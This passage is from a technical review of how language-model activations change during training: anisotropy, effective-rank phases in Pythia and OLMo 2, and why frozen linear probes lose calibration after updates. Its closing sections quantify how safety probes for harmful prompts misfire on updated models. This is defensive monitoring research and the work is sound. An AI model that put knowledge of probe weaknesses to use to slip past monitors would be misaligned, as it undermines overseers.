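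Researchers who sample few checkpoints of Pythia 1B could mistake the anomaly at step 116,000 for a sudden change in geometry. They can check by comparing that checkpoint with the public ones at steps 115,000 and 117,000. He et al. measured weights here, so it is still unclear whether the activations at step 116,000 are equally unusual.

### Rare tokens and the softmax loss

The oldest explanation for anisotropy, proposed by Gao and colleagues (2019), is that a language's many rare tokens push the representations towards a particular direction. Biś and colleagues (2021) traced this to the steady updates that softmax gives to rare and unused tokens.

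Let w_v be token v's row of the output matrix, and let p_v be the probability that the model gives to that token. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_v is (p_v − 1)h if v is the correct next token and p_v h otherwise. Gradient descent therefore moves the correct token's row towards h and all other rows away from it. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these movements sum to zero, so the mean row would never move under plain gradient descent.

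Adam upsets this balance. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 rare tokens have 0.0001 each. Gradient descent moves the correct row towards h by 0.1 units and each rare row away by 0.0001 units, so the updates sum to zero. Adam's first step moves every row by the same amount, one towards h and 1,000 away from it, so the mean row moves away from h. This fits with research cited by Holmström and colleagues that links anisotropy to Adam.

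A direction shared by the rows of the output matrix doesn't explain one shared by the activations. A vector common to all rows has no effect on the loss, so it adds nothing to the gradient on h. The direction would reach the residual stream if the model reused its output matrix as its input embedding, but Pythia keeps the two separate. More likely, the activations share a mean because it is useful to the model. In the last layer, the mean μ adds μ · w_v to the score of token v in every context, so it can serve as a constant preference for common words. Pythia's output layer has no separate bias term to do this, and in several models the outlier dimensions in the last layer have this role.

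### Evidence that anisotropy comes from self-attention

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the rare-token explanation on models where it should not apply. Models that read and predict characters or bytes have small vocabularies with few rare items. All the character-level models they tested were still clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic than the others. In three families of speech models, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Image transformers varied, and two types were close to isotropic. Most convolutional image networks were isotropic.

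They also tested whether a shared mean explains this by correlating the mean's length with the average cosine across each model's layers. They found no significant correlation for several models, including GPT-2. A shared mean could still be the explanation, because the average cosine depends on the ratio of m to s. For example, a layer with m = s = 10 has an average cosine of 0.5, while a deeper layer with m = 20 and s = 40 has a longer mean but an average cosine of 0.2.

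To look for an architectural cause of anisotropy, Godey and colleagues added the same vector to a set of random embeddings and fed them to an untrained transformer block. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the length of the added vector. Longer vectors also made attention sharper, with more weight on fewer tokens. They then examined training checkpoints from MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with public intermediate weights. As attention became sharper during training, the average query and average key of many heads drifted along the same line, in either the same or opposite directions. They suggest that sharp attention requires this drift, which in turn makes the activations anisotropic.

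Part of this argument is doubtful, because alignment between the average query and the average key makes attention scores larger without making attention sharper. A token's attention score for position j is q · k_j, which equals q · k̄ + q · (k_j − k̄), where k̄ is the average key. The first term is the same for every position, so it doesn't affect the softmax output. A long average query can still sharpen attention, because it gives every token the same preference for certain keys, as in an attention sink. The MultiBERT evidence is also correlational, comes from one training run of an encoder, and concerns queries and keys instead of the residual stream.

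### Training that favours certain directions

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation of anisotropy. They assume that the representations of related tokens lie near a curved surface, where tangent directions run along the surface and normal directions point away from it. A small enough piece of a curved surface is nearly flat. On a circle of radius 1, for example, the squared straight-line distance between two points is about 8% less than the squared arc length when the arc is 1, but only 0.08% less when the arc is 0.1. If frequent tokens stay close to their central positions, training mostly involves nearly flat pieces, and the researchers argue that it then amplifies the tangent directions.

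Bernas and colleagues first measured how far each token's input embedding was, on average, from its mean position across checkpoints after the early phase of training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, more frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In EuroBERT, the correlation was about −0.2 for the 210M model and 0.1 for the 610M model. They suggest that EuroBERT differs because it hides half the tokens during training and balances its languages more evenly.

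The second test compares gradients with directions extracted from the activations, used as a proxy for the tangent directions. These directions contained an unusually large amount of the gradient's energy, and a much larger share of its anisotropy than the same number of normal directions. This supports the idea that training concentrates its changes in a few directions. That would explain concentrated variance better than it would explain a shared mean, because tokens can move both ways along a favoured direction. The embedding result is even less direct evidence of a shared mean, since it measures how much individual weights move, not whether activations point the same way.

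### Pythia models that are close to isotropic

*Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that some Pythia models are close to isotropic. Pythia models use self-attention and learn from text with a long tail of rare tokens, so neither can be enough to make a model anisotropic. Godey and colleagues also found image transformers that were nearly isotropic, which is further evidence against their title's claim that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention.

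The choice of layer could explain some of the disagreement. If Pythia resembles the four families whose average cosine drops in the last two layers, a Pythia model could be close to isotropic at its output and strongly anisotropic in the middle. Holmström and colleagues did not include Pythia, so their results don't show whether it does. The growing mean row in Pythia's output matrix does not contradict this explanation, because it is a property of the weights and has no effect on the predictions.

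The evidence fits a combination of causes better than a single one. Attention can strengthen a shared direction that already exists, Adam can create one in the output matrix, and a shared direction can give the model a constant bias toward common words. The strength of the anisotropy probably depends on the architecture and training recipe, but nobody seems to have varied these one at a time while tracking the average cosine in every layer.

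### Whether anisotropy harms the model

One claimed harm is the stolen probability effect, in which a model can't give certain tokens a high probability in any context. *Shrink the longest* (2025) attributes it to short embeddings combined with generally positive cosine similarity. If three tokens have the output rows (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the third token's score is always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. This remains true after we subtract the shared vector (2, 0), which leaves the rows (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). The effect in this example comes from the third row lying between the other two, and the shared direction contributes nothing to it.

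Training experiments also suggest that a high average cosine does little damage by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the cosine similarity between different tokens. It averaged 20.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 21.1 with ordinary training. Their own objective, which makes the model predict the next token's early-layer activation, raised the average to 23.6. The gain therefore seems to come from the prediction task and not simply from spreading the activations out.

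Finished models with strong anisotropy often perform well. Qwen3 8B and SmolLM3 3B have an average cosine of 0.99 and the two highest transfer scores in the table above, but OPT 6.7B has the same cosine and the lowest score. These models differ in training data and size, so the comparison can't show that anisotropy helps, but it is evidence against anisotropy being a serious handicap. Holmström and colleagues review other work that found that anisotropy has little effect on text clustering and that making a model less isotropic during fine-tuning can improve its results. Activations that form distinct clusters, which a classifier may need, also can't be evenly spread.

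Most of the documented problems affect measurements of the activations. Similarity scores come out too high, and methods that keep only the highest-variance directions miss information that a probe can still find. A changing mean also causes problems for frozen tools such as probes. A frozen probe keeps the threshold that suited the old mean, while the model's later layers keep training and can adapt to the new one.

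## Effective rank: collapse, expansion and compression during pretraining

The eigenvalues of the activation covariance show whether activations vary around their mean along thousands of directions or only a few. The average cosine between activations gives little information about this spread. In the most closely studied open models, the number of directions in use drops sharply at the start of pretraining, grows two- to threefold, and then shrinks again.

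### RankMe and alpha-ReQ

To reduce the d eigenvalues to one number, Li and colleagues use a form of effective rank known as RankMe. If the eigenvalues are σ_1 to σ_d, direction i holds a share p_i = σ_i / (σ_1 + … + σ_d) of the variance, and

RankMe = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i).

The exponent is the entropy of the shares. RankMe equals d if all directions have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it.

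If d is 4 and every eigenvalue is 1, each share is 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, and RankMe is 4. If one eigenvalue then rises to 100, its share becomes 0.971, the other three shares fall to 0.0097 each, and RankMe drops to about 1.2. The activations still vary as much as before in the other three directions. RankMe can therefore fall either because variance shrank in many directions or because it grew in a few.

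RankMe also doesn't depend on the scale or orientation of the activations. Doubling every activation multiplies all the eigenvalues by four, which leaves their shares unchanged, and rotating the activations doesn't change the eigenvalues. Two checkpoints can therefore have the same RankMe even if their activations vary along entirely different directions.

In language models the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law, σ_i ∝ i^(−α), and alpha-ReQ is the fitted exponent α. In four dimensions, α = 1 gives eigenvalues in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and RankMe is 3.5. With α = 2 the proportions are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and RankMe is 2.4. A larger alpha-ReQ means more concentrated variance and usually a lower RankMe. Unlike RankMe, alpha-ReQ doesn't grow with the number of coordinates, so it is easier to compare across model sizes. One outlying eigenvalue also tends to affect alpha-ReQ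 less than it affects RankMe, because the fit uses the whole spectrum.

### Three phases in OLMo 2 and Pythia

Li and colleagues took 15,000 texts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and cut each to at most 512 tokens. They ran the texts through checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 7B and of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They computed both measures from the last-layer activations of each text's last token.

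RankMe, a measure of effective rank, first collapsed while the learning rate was still ramping up, in a phase called "warmup". At step 1,000, OLMo 2 7B produced repetitive text that had little to do with its prompt. In the "entropy-seeking" phase that followed, RankMe rose two- to threefold and alpha-ReQ, which measures how quickly the eigenvalues of the activation covariance decay, fell. In the "compression-seeking" phase, RankMe fell again and alpha-ReQ rose as variance built up in the leading directions. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout, so these changes are not visible in the loss curve.

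The pattern held in Pythia models below 1 billion parameters and on other text collections. In OLMo 2 1B, it also held when the number and length of the texts changed. Alpha-ReQ showed the same phases as RankMe, so a single outlying eigenvalue is unlikely to have caused them.

Li and colleagues conclude that the last layer is enough to track the changes because intermediate layers went through the same three phases. This is reasonable for tracking the order of the phases but not the size of the changes, because effective rank can differ a hundredfold between the middle and last layers of one model.

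Effective rank can rise again after compression. In OLMo 2 7B, it rose and fell again late in a run of about 4 trillion tokens. Pythia's training stopped at about 300 billion tokens, so its models' effective rank might also have risen again with more training. A checkpoint's position in the run is therefore a poor guide to whether its effective rank is rising or falling.

### Short phrases during expansion, question answering during compression

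Li and colleagues also asked what the Pythia models were learning in each phase. Their memorisation score is the rank correlation between a model's probabilities and those of a simple predictor, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. On TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions, 89% of these stretches were at most five tokens long, so the predictor mostly captures n-grams (short token sequences).

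In Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, the memorisation score rose during expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA jumped around the time memorisation peaked, and most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and learn to use longer contexts during compression.

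The memorisation result supports the first half of this conclusion fairly directly. The second half is less certain. Answering trivia questions without a supporting passage requires both knowing the facts and using the whole question, so the late gain could come from facts that take a long time to learn.

The correlations between geometry and accuracy are weaker evidence. Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated with alpha-ReQ at 0.54 to 0.84 and with RankMe at −0.62 to −0.89, depending on the model. Accuracy rises with training almost regardless of geometry, so any measure that drifts one way for most of the run would correlate with it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mainly correlational.

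### A toy model with the same phases

To find out why effective rank changes direction, Li and colleagues studied a much simpler system. It computes features from its input with one matrix, multiplies them by a matrix of output weights W, and applies a softmax to predict a class, which stands for the next token. Let F hold the features, one row per example, and let A hold the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers. Gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the two matrices by

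ΔF = −η A Wᵀ and ΔW = −η Fᵀ A.

Under these rules, FᵀF and WWᵀ change at the same rate. If they start out equal they stay equal, so F and W keep the same singular values s_i (the lengths of a matrix's action along its main directions) and share the directions themselves. Each singular value then changes at the rate

ds_i/dt = −η g_i s_i,

where g_i measures how the remaining errors line up with direction i. The squared singular values of F, once centred, are proportional to the covariance eigenvalues.

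Li and colleagues stress that each direction grows in proportion to its current size, so new information accumulates in the dominant directions. But proportional growth alone can't lower the effective rank. If singular values of 4 and 2 both grow by 10%, to 4.4 and 2.2, their shares of the variance stay the same. Compression requires the dominant direction to grow by a larger percentage than the others, and whether it does depends on g_i.

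The simulation followed this pattern. The features of frequent classes separated first, and F and W aligned. As predictions for frequent classes became more confident, the whole space expanded and effective rank rose. When rare classes began to separate, there were too few dimensions to give each its own direction, so the system reused existing directions. After about 200 steps, the largest singular value began to outgrow the others, and effective rank fell.

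The compression phase disappeared in two control experiments, one with equally frequent classes and one with three feature dimensions for four classes, enough to place each class at its own corner of a tetrahedron. In both, effective rank kept growing after the initial phase. When squared error replaced cross-entropy loss, effective rank also expanded steadily but soon levelled off. In the toy model, compression therefore requires unequal class frequencies, fewer than K − 1 feature dimensions for K classes, and cross-entropy loss. Language models meet all three conditions, since a few tokens are far more common than the rest, the vocabulary is much larger than d, and training uses cross-entropy.

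The toy model's results may not carry over to transformers. The derivation approximates the loss as linear in the model's outputs and assumes that learning one example doesn't affect any other, whereas in a transformer all examples share the same weights. The toy model also uses plain gradient descent, while developers train language models with optimisers such as Adam, whose steps are not proportional to the gradient. The mechanism in the toy model could plausibly explain the phases in Pythia and OLMo 2, but nobody seems to have tested it by changing the token frequencies or vocabulary size of a real language model.

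### The directions with the most variance matter little for SciQ

Li and colleagues tested how much the leading eigen-directions contribute to performance. They measured a model's SciQ accuracy after removing the 10 or 50 directions with the most variance from its representations, and again after keeping only those directions. Each SciQ question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

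| Model | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | All directions | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 22.5 | 31.8 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 23.2 | 32.4 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 21.9 | 31.7 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 20.2 | 32.7 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 90.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 19.9 | 32.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.5 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 97.0 |

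Every model did worse than chance when it kept only the top 10 directions, and removing those directions changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. Even models that kept only the top 50 did just slightly better than chance, and removing those 50 did not lower accuracy.

These few directions can hold much of the variance. If the eigenvalues follow a power law over 4,096 directions, the top 10 hold about a third of the variance when α is 1 and about three-quarters when α is 1.5. In these models, the useful information therefore lies mostly outside the high-variance directions, at least for SciQ. The language probe from the previous section failed in the same way when it had only the two highest-variance directions.

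Li and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over the full spectrum, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because they didn't remove the directions with the least variance. The useful directions might all lie between the 50th and, say, the 500th. Either way, RankMe can fall a long way when variance grows along the top few directions, even if the directions that the answers depend on don't change. A compression phase is therefore not evidence that a concept has become harder to read.

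### Fine-tuning expands, reinforcement learning compresses

Effective rank also changes after pretraining. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, through three stages of further training. RankMe, a measure of effective rank, rose throughout supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses. It kept rising during direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses. RankMe then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded for answers that a program confirms are correct.

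As effective rank fell, the model's answers became less varied. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model was more likely than its predecessor to solve a problem from a mathematics competition at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model better at solutions it already favoured while narrowing the range it would try. It is unknown whether the lower effective rank caused this.

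Li and colleagues also fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on the same dialogue data. Checkpoints with more pretraining had lower loss on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but on a different set of instructions the loss stopped improving or got slightly worse. They associate this weaker transfer with a rise in RankMe over pretraining. That rise is hard to reconcile with a compression phase unless these checkpoints came from a later expansion.

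Whether effective rank rises or falls matters for frozen probes and steering vectors. Most direct tests of frozen probes use fine-tuned or updated models. If effective rank rose in those models, as it did in Tülu, the tests covered the opposite of the compression in late pretraining.

### Replications and a contradiction from 2026

The closest replication is by Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They ran 96 long documents through 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, and for each document computed the covariance of its tokens around the document's own mean. As a measure of dimension, they used the participation ratio,

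(Σ_i σ_i)² / Σ_i σ_i²,

which also equals d when all eigenvalues are equal and 1 when one dominates. It dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training, and Song and colleagues relate the pattern to the phases that Li and colleagues found. They had discarded the first few tokens and any token with an unusually long vector, so massive activations can't be responsible. At the end of training, the typical document in the second half of the layers varied along about 27 directions.

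Song and colleagues used the participation ratio and the distance between document means to map the region where activations of fully trained models lie. Pythia 1.4B's deeper layers started inside that region at step 0, had left it by step 256, and were mostly back by step 512. Researchers who load only the checkpoints at every 1,000 steps would miss these changes.

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, trained a randomly initialised model with the Qwen3 0.6B architecture to forecast time series instead of text. Its effective rank, averaged over 28 layers, fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. They report a later expansion too, but every layer ended with a lower rank than it started with. Early collapse therefore doesn't depend on language. It also didn't require fewer dimensions than classes, because this model had 1,024 of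 each, and the toy model's initial phase still occurred when its dimensions were no longer fewer than its classes.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) supports the later phases with a different method. It estimated how much information the activations of OLMo 2 7B hold about the input tokens and about the upcoming tokens. The method scales each activation to length one, measures its closeness to a set of random directions, and computes the entropy of the result. Early in pretraining, the activations gained information about the upcoming tokens. Later, they slowly lost information about the input that didn't help predict those tokens.

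Conklin and colleagues also found that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggled to compress late in training, whereas Li and colleagues saw compression in Pythia models as small as 160 million parameters. Both results can be right because the two groups mean different things by "compression". Concentrating variance in a few directions lowers RankMe but need not discard information, as the SciQ experiment illustrates, so a small model could lower its RankMe without discarding information.

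The clearest contradiction comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that during ordinary next-token training, effective rank in the last layer fell quickly and steadily, then stayed low instead of expanding. They used the same entropy formula as RankMe but applied it to all the tokens in a training batch, which mixed English, Chinese, code and mathematics.

| Study | Activations measured | Course of the measure during training |
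|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Last token of 15,000 web texts, last layer | Falls, rises two- to threefold, falls |
| Song and colleagues | Tokens within each of 96 documents, without first or very long vectors | Falls, recovers, falls late |
| Roger and colleagues | All tokens except the first, time series, all layers | Falls from 440 to 10 in 500 steps, then expands somewhat |
| Conklin and colleagues | Direction of each activation, averaged over all layers | Expands, then compresses |
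| Zhang and colleagues | All tokens in a batch, last layer | Falls quickly and stays low |

Several differences could explain the disagreement. Activations from every token vary for reasons that largely don't affect last tokens, such as position in the text and massive activations on first tokens. A mixture of languages and code can also put much of the variance into the few directions that separate them. Zhang and colleagues measured at fixed intervals, so they could have missed a brief collapse and recovery like the one in Pythia 1.4B, but not a later, longer expansion. The choice of tokens or the training recipe is therefore the more likely explanation.

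Their experiment also shows that models with the same next-token loss can have different effective ranks, depending on how they were trained. When they added a second objective, predicting an early layer's activation for the next token, the rank stayed much higher. In their 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the loss on held-out text was 2.006 with or without this objective.

### When cosine, effective rank and nearest-neighbour dimension disagree

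Zhang and colleagues found the average cosine rising while effective rank fell, but both can rise at once because effective rank is computed from the covariance, which excludes the mean. If the mean grows while the token-specific part of each activation keeps its length, the average cosine rises. If that part also spreads from 100 equally used directions to 200, RankMe doubles.

Cosine similarity and RankMe are also sensitive to different kinds of outlier. A constant outlier dimension raises the cosine but adds no variance, so it doesn't affect RankMe. Massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens, barely change the average cosine but can sharply lower RankMe. For example, activations of length 10 spread evenly over 1,000 directions have a RankMe of 1,000. If one token in a hundred also has a value of 3,000 in some coordinate, that coordinate's variance is about 89,000, compared with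 a total of 100 for the rest, and RankMe falls to about 1.02. Li and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using only the last token of each text. Outlier dimensions do vary somewhat between tokens, so they could still affect RankMe, but nobody seems to have recomputed the phases without them.

Different formulas for effective rank also give different values. If one eigenvalue is 100 and 900 others are each 1, RankMe is about 631 and the participation ratio is about 92, because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which gives the largest one more weight. Song and colleagues' figure of 27 directions therefore can't be compared with a RankMe value.

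Nearest-neighbour estimates count the directions in which a point can move locally, whereas effective rank counts those that the whole cloud occupies. For each point, the method compares the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points lie evenly on a surface of dimension D, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/D, because the two distances become more alike in higher dimensions.

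A one-dimensional curve can have a high effective rank. As t runs from 0 to 2π, the point (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t) traces a loop through 100 dimensions. Every coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and no two are correlated, so RankMe is 100. The nearest-neighbour dimension is 1 because the loop is a curve.

Bernas and colleagues applied both measures to MLP activations across training. The table gives their averages over the first and last group of checkpoints.

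| Model and layer | Effective rank | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, middle | 261 → 204 | 76 → 68 |
| Pythia 410M, last | 4.4 → 2.2 | 16 → 12 |
| SmolLM2 360M, middle | 235 → 214 | 73 → 64 |
| SmolLM2 360M, last | 31 → 1.9 | 30 → 15 |
| EuroBERT 210M, middle | 164 → 7 | 52 → 34 |

In the middle layers of the two decoder models, effective rank is about three times the nearest-neighbour dimension, as it would be for a curved, fairly thin surface that winds through many directions. Bernas and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but their figures show the opposite in the last layers and in the middle of EuroBERT. In Pythia's last layer, a single direction accounts for at least 70% of the variance. Two distant clusters could produce this, because the distance between them would account for most of the variance while each point's nearest neighbours would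 still be in its own cluster.

The slow decline in Pythia's middle layer fits the compression phase. Bernas and colleagues started measuring at step 10,000, too late to see the collapse and probably most of the expansion. They also measured the cosine similarity of the leading eigen-directions between successive checkpoints. In Pythia 410M's middle layer, it rose from about 0.89 early on to 0.98 at the end, so these directions were nearly fixed by then. In SmolLM2's last layer, it stayed between 0.54 and 0.78, although those checkpoints are 160,000 steps apart, compared with about 4,000 for Pythia.

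### Sample size and the choice of text

A covariance matrix estimated from M activations has at most M − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so 100 texts with one token each cannot give a RankMe above 99. Even large samples give values that are too low. If activations spread evenly over d directions and M is larger than d, the estimate is about d · e^(−d/2M). For Pythia 12B, with 5,120 coordinates and 15,000 texts, the estimate would be about 4,300 instead of 5,120. The error shrinks as variance becomes more concentrated, so a fixed sample understates the peak of an expansion more than the low point of a collapse. Li and colleagues say about 10,000 samples are needed. Bernas and colleagues used 100 texts of about 100 tokens each, and tokens from the same text are not independent, so the higher values they report are less reliable.

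Effective rank depends as much on the choice of text. Before fine-tuning on time series, Qwen3 0.6B had an effective rank of about 165 on Wikipedia text and about 50 on time series. Fine-tuning cut its rank on Wikipedia text to about 25. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need to use the same texts, and a curve measured on general web pages may not hold for the inputs a particular probe is used on.

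### Whether the phases follow the learning rate

Two results are evidence against the learning rate schedule causing both the early collapse and the later compression, even though the rate is rising during the first and falling during the second. The toy model produces all three phases with a fixed learning rate. In OLMo 2 7B, the rank expands and compresses a second time, which a learning rate that only declines can't easily explain.

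The contradictory result from Zhang and colleagues points the other way. They raised the learning rate over 2,000 steps, held it constant for most of training and lowered it only at the end, whereas Pythia and OLMo 2 lowered it gradually after the peak. Perhaps a gradual decline allows an expansion that a constant high rate prevents. But rank fell early under a constant rate, so variance can concentrate without the learning rate declining.

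Settling the question would take several runs that differ only in schedule. The closest study is *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), which covers 108 models of 4 to 75 million parameters trained with different learning rates, decay settings, batch sizes and weight decay. It found that effective rank helps to predict performance but doesn't determine it. But it measured the rank of the output matrix, and the rank of the activations can change while the rank of that matrix stays the same.

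## Why a frozen linear probe fails while the concept stays readable

A linear probe computes a score s = w · h + b from the activation h and compares it with a threshold T. When a frozen probe is used on a later checkpoint, w, b and T stay the same, but h comes from a changed model. A new probe trained on that checkpoint is fitted to the new activations, so it can work well where the frozen one fails.

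### How a change in geometry reaches the score

Let the average activation be m + δ/2 for texts that have the concept and m − δ/2 for texts that don't. Here m is the midpoint between the two classes and δ is the difference between them. If Σ is the covariance within each class, three numbers describe the scores:

midpoint = w · m + b

gap = w · δ

spread = √(wᵀΣw)

If the scores of each class follow a bell curve, then

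AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 · spread)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The midpoint doesn't appear in this formula because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. The share of texts that the probe flags depends on all three numbers.

If every activation shifts by Δm, every score shifts by w · Δm. AUROC stays the same, but the fixed threshold T is now too high or too low.

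Scaling all activations by the same factor scales the gap and the spread equally, so AUROC again stays the same. But b doesn't scale with them, so if w · m was 10 and b was −10 to cancel it, shrinking the activations by 10% lowers the midpoint from 0 to −1. The product w · m can be large in models with strong anisotropy, where the mean is several times longer than the part of an activation that differs between tokens.

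Adding variance σ² along a unit direction u raises the variance of the probe's scores by (w · u)²σ², where w is the probe's weight vector. The gap between the two classes' mean scores stays the same while the spread grows, so AUROC falls. If the concept direction δ rotates away from w, the gap shrinks and AUROC falls towards 0.5.

### A small weight on an outlier coordinate

Suppose a probe's scores average −1 for texts without the concept and +1 for texts with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. With the threshold at 0, the probe wrongly flags 16% of the negative texts, and its AUROC is 0.92. The probe also has a weight of 0.02 on an outlier coordinate with a standard deviation of 5, perhaps only because of chance patterns in its training examples. This coordinate contributes 0.01 of the score's within-class variance of 1, which is too little to notice at this checkpoint.

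If the coordinate's mean rises by 50, every score rises by 1. The probe then flags half of the negative texts, but its AUROC is still 0.92. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation rises from 5 to 50, the coordinate adds 1 to the variance of the scores instead of 0.01. This raises the scores' standard deviation to about 1.41 and lowers AUROC to 0.84.

The table adds the 10% shrinkage from above and a 60-degree rotation of the concept direction. The rotation row assumes that w originally pointed along δ and that the activations vary equally in all directions.

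| Change by the later checkpoint | Negatives flagged | Positives flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Outlier coordinate's mean rises by 50 | 50% | 98% | 0.92 |
| All activations shrink by 10% | 2% | 46% | 0.92 |
| Outlier coordinate's standard deviation rises from 5 to 50 | 24% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Concept direction rotates by 60° | 31% | 69% | 0.76 |

In every row, a new probe would again reach an AUROC of 0.92 by moving its threshold, dropping the outlier coordinate, or following the rotated direction.

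A shift of 50 is plausible for a probe that averages over tokens. If a massive activation on the first token grows from 500 to 3,000, the average for that coordinate in a 50-token text rises by 50. The rise is smaller in longer texts, so growth in one massive activation can add variance across texts as well as move the mean.

Standardising the inputs does not remove the problem, because the stored means and standard deviations are frozen too. With a stored standard deviation of 5, the weight of 0.02 becomes 0.1 and the rise of 50 becomes 10 standard deviations, so the probe's score still rises by 1. Coordinates with a large mean and a small spread are affected most. If the mean was 500, a 10% increase is a rise of 50.

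### The best probe can change when only the covariance does

When both classes have the same covariance, the best linear classifier is

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

the inverse covariance times the difference of the class means. The first section gave an example in two dimensions, where the variances are 5, the covariance between the coordinates is 4, and the class means differ by (2, 0). The best probe is proportional to (5, −4), and it places the class means 1.49 standard deviations apart. It uses the second coordinate, which contains no information about the class, to cancel noise in the first.

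Suppose the class means stay where they are, but the covariance between the coordinates changes from 4 to −4. A new probe would be proportional to (5, 4) and would separate the classes as well as before. The frozen probe now adds the noise that it used to cancel. Along its direction, the class means are only 0.52 standard deviations apart, and its AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.64. The old and new best probes are 77 degrees apart, although the concept direction hasn't moved.

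A simpler probe that uses only the difference of the means, (1, 0), has a lower initial AUROC, 0.74, but stays at 0.74 after the change. In this example, the probe that also uses the covariance loses more AUROC when the covariance changes.

Trained probes in real models seem to rely heavily on the covariance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 probes with the direction in which the two classes differ. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the typical weight vector was more than 70 degrees from the class difference. The weights also varied more than the class difference when the training data changed. The researchers trained each probe five times on different subsets of the questions, and the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 and 0.84 in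 the two models, compared with 0.99 for the class difference.

The angle between two probes trained on different checkpoints combines the effects of concept rotation, covariance change and sampling noise. The angle alone is also weak evidence of how much worse the older probe performs on the later checkpoint. Shire and Kim describe a study by Tsatsos that moved probes from base models to their instruction-tuned and distilled successors, and found that the angle between the models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked.

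### Whether probes rely on outlier coordinates

An outlier coordinate can also encode the label. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five two-way classification tasks. They defined an outlier as a coordinate with at least five times the average variance. In each fine-tuned model, they took the outlier with the highest variance and searched for the threshold on it that best predicted the label.

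This one-coordinate rule was on average 2.9% less accurate than the full model in GPT-2, 6.1% less accurate in ALBERT, 7.5% in Pythia 160M, and 16% to 19% in BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Results also varied between tasks. In Pythia 410M, the rule matched the full model's 91.4% accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question, but at judging whether one sentence implies another, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 47.7%, no better than guessing.

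These results are weak evidence about probes on a model during pretraining. Fine-tuning, unlike pretraining, trains the model to separate exactly these classes, and it may push the label into coordinates that already vary a lot. Earlier sections also described probes that could identify a text's language, and models that could answer science questions, without the highest-variance directions. A probe is therefore unlikely to need the outliers in general, but it can still give them some weight.

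Rudman and colleagues also found that GPT-2's top three outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning, but their variance grew and their means fell. A coordinate can therefore remain an outlier while both quantities in the worked example change.

### Public model updates move thresholds and barely change rankings

Shire and Kim measured how much real updates damage a probe for harmful prompts. They set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then applied the frozen probe to each model's successor. Their main results cover 16 updates, two of which they tested on a second dataset, giving 18 combinations of update and dataset, or cells. Each cell uses the layer that gave the best probe before the update.

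AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cells. But the false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts that the probe flagged, at least doubled in ten cells and fell by more than half in one. The table shows five of the cells. Its second column is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
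|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | ×17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to fine-tuned | ×5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
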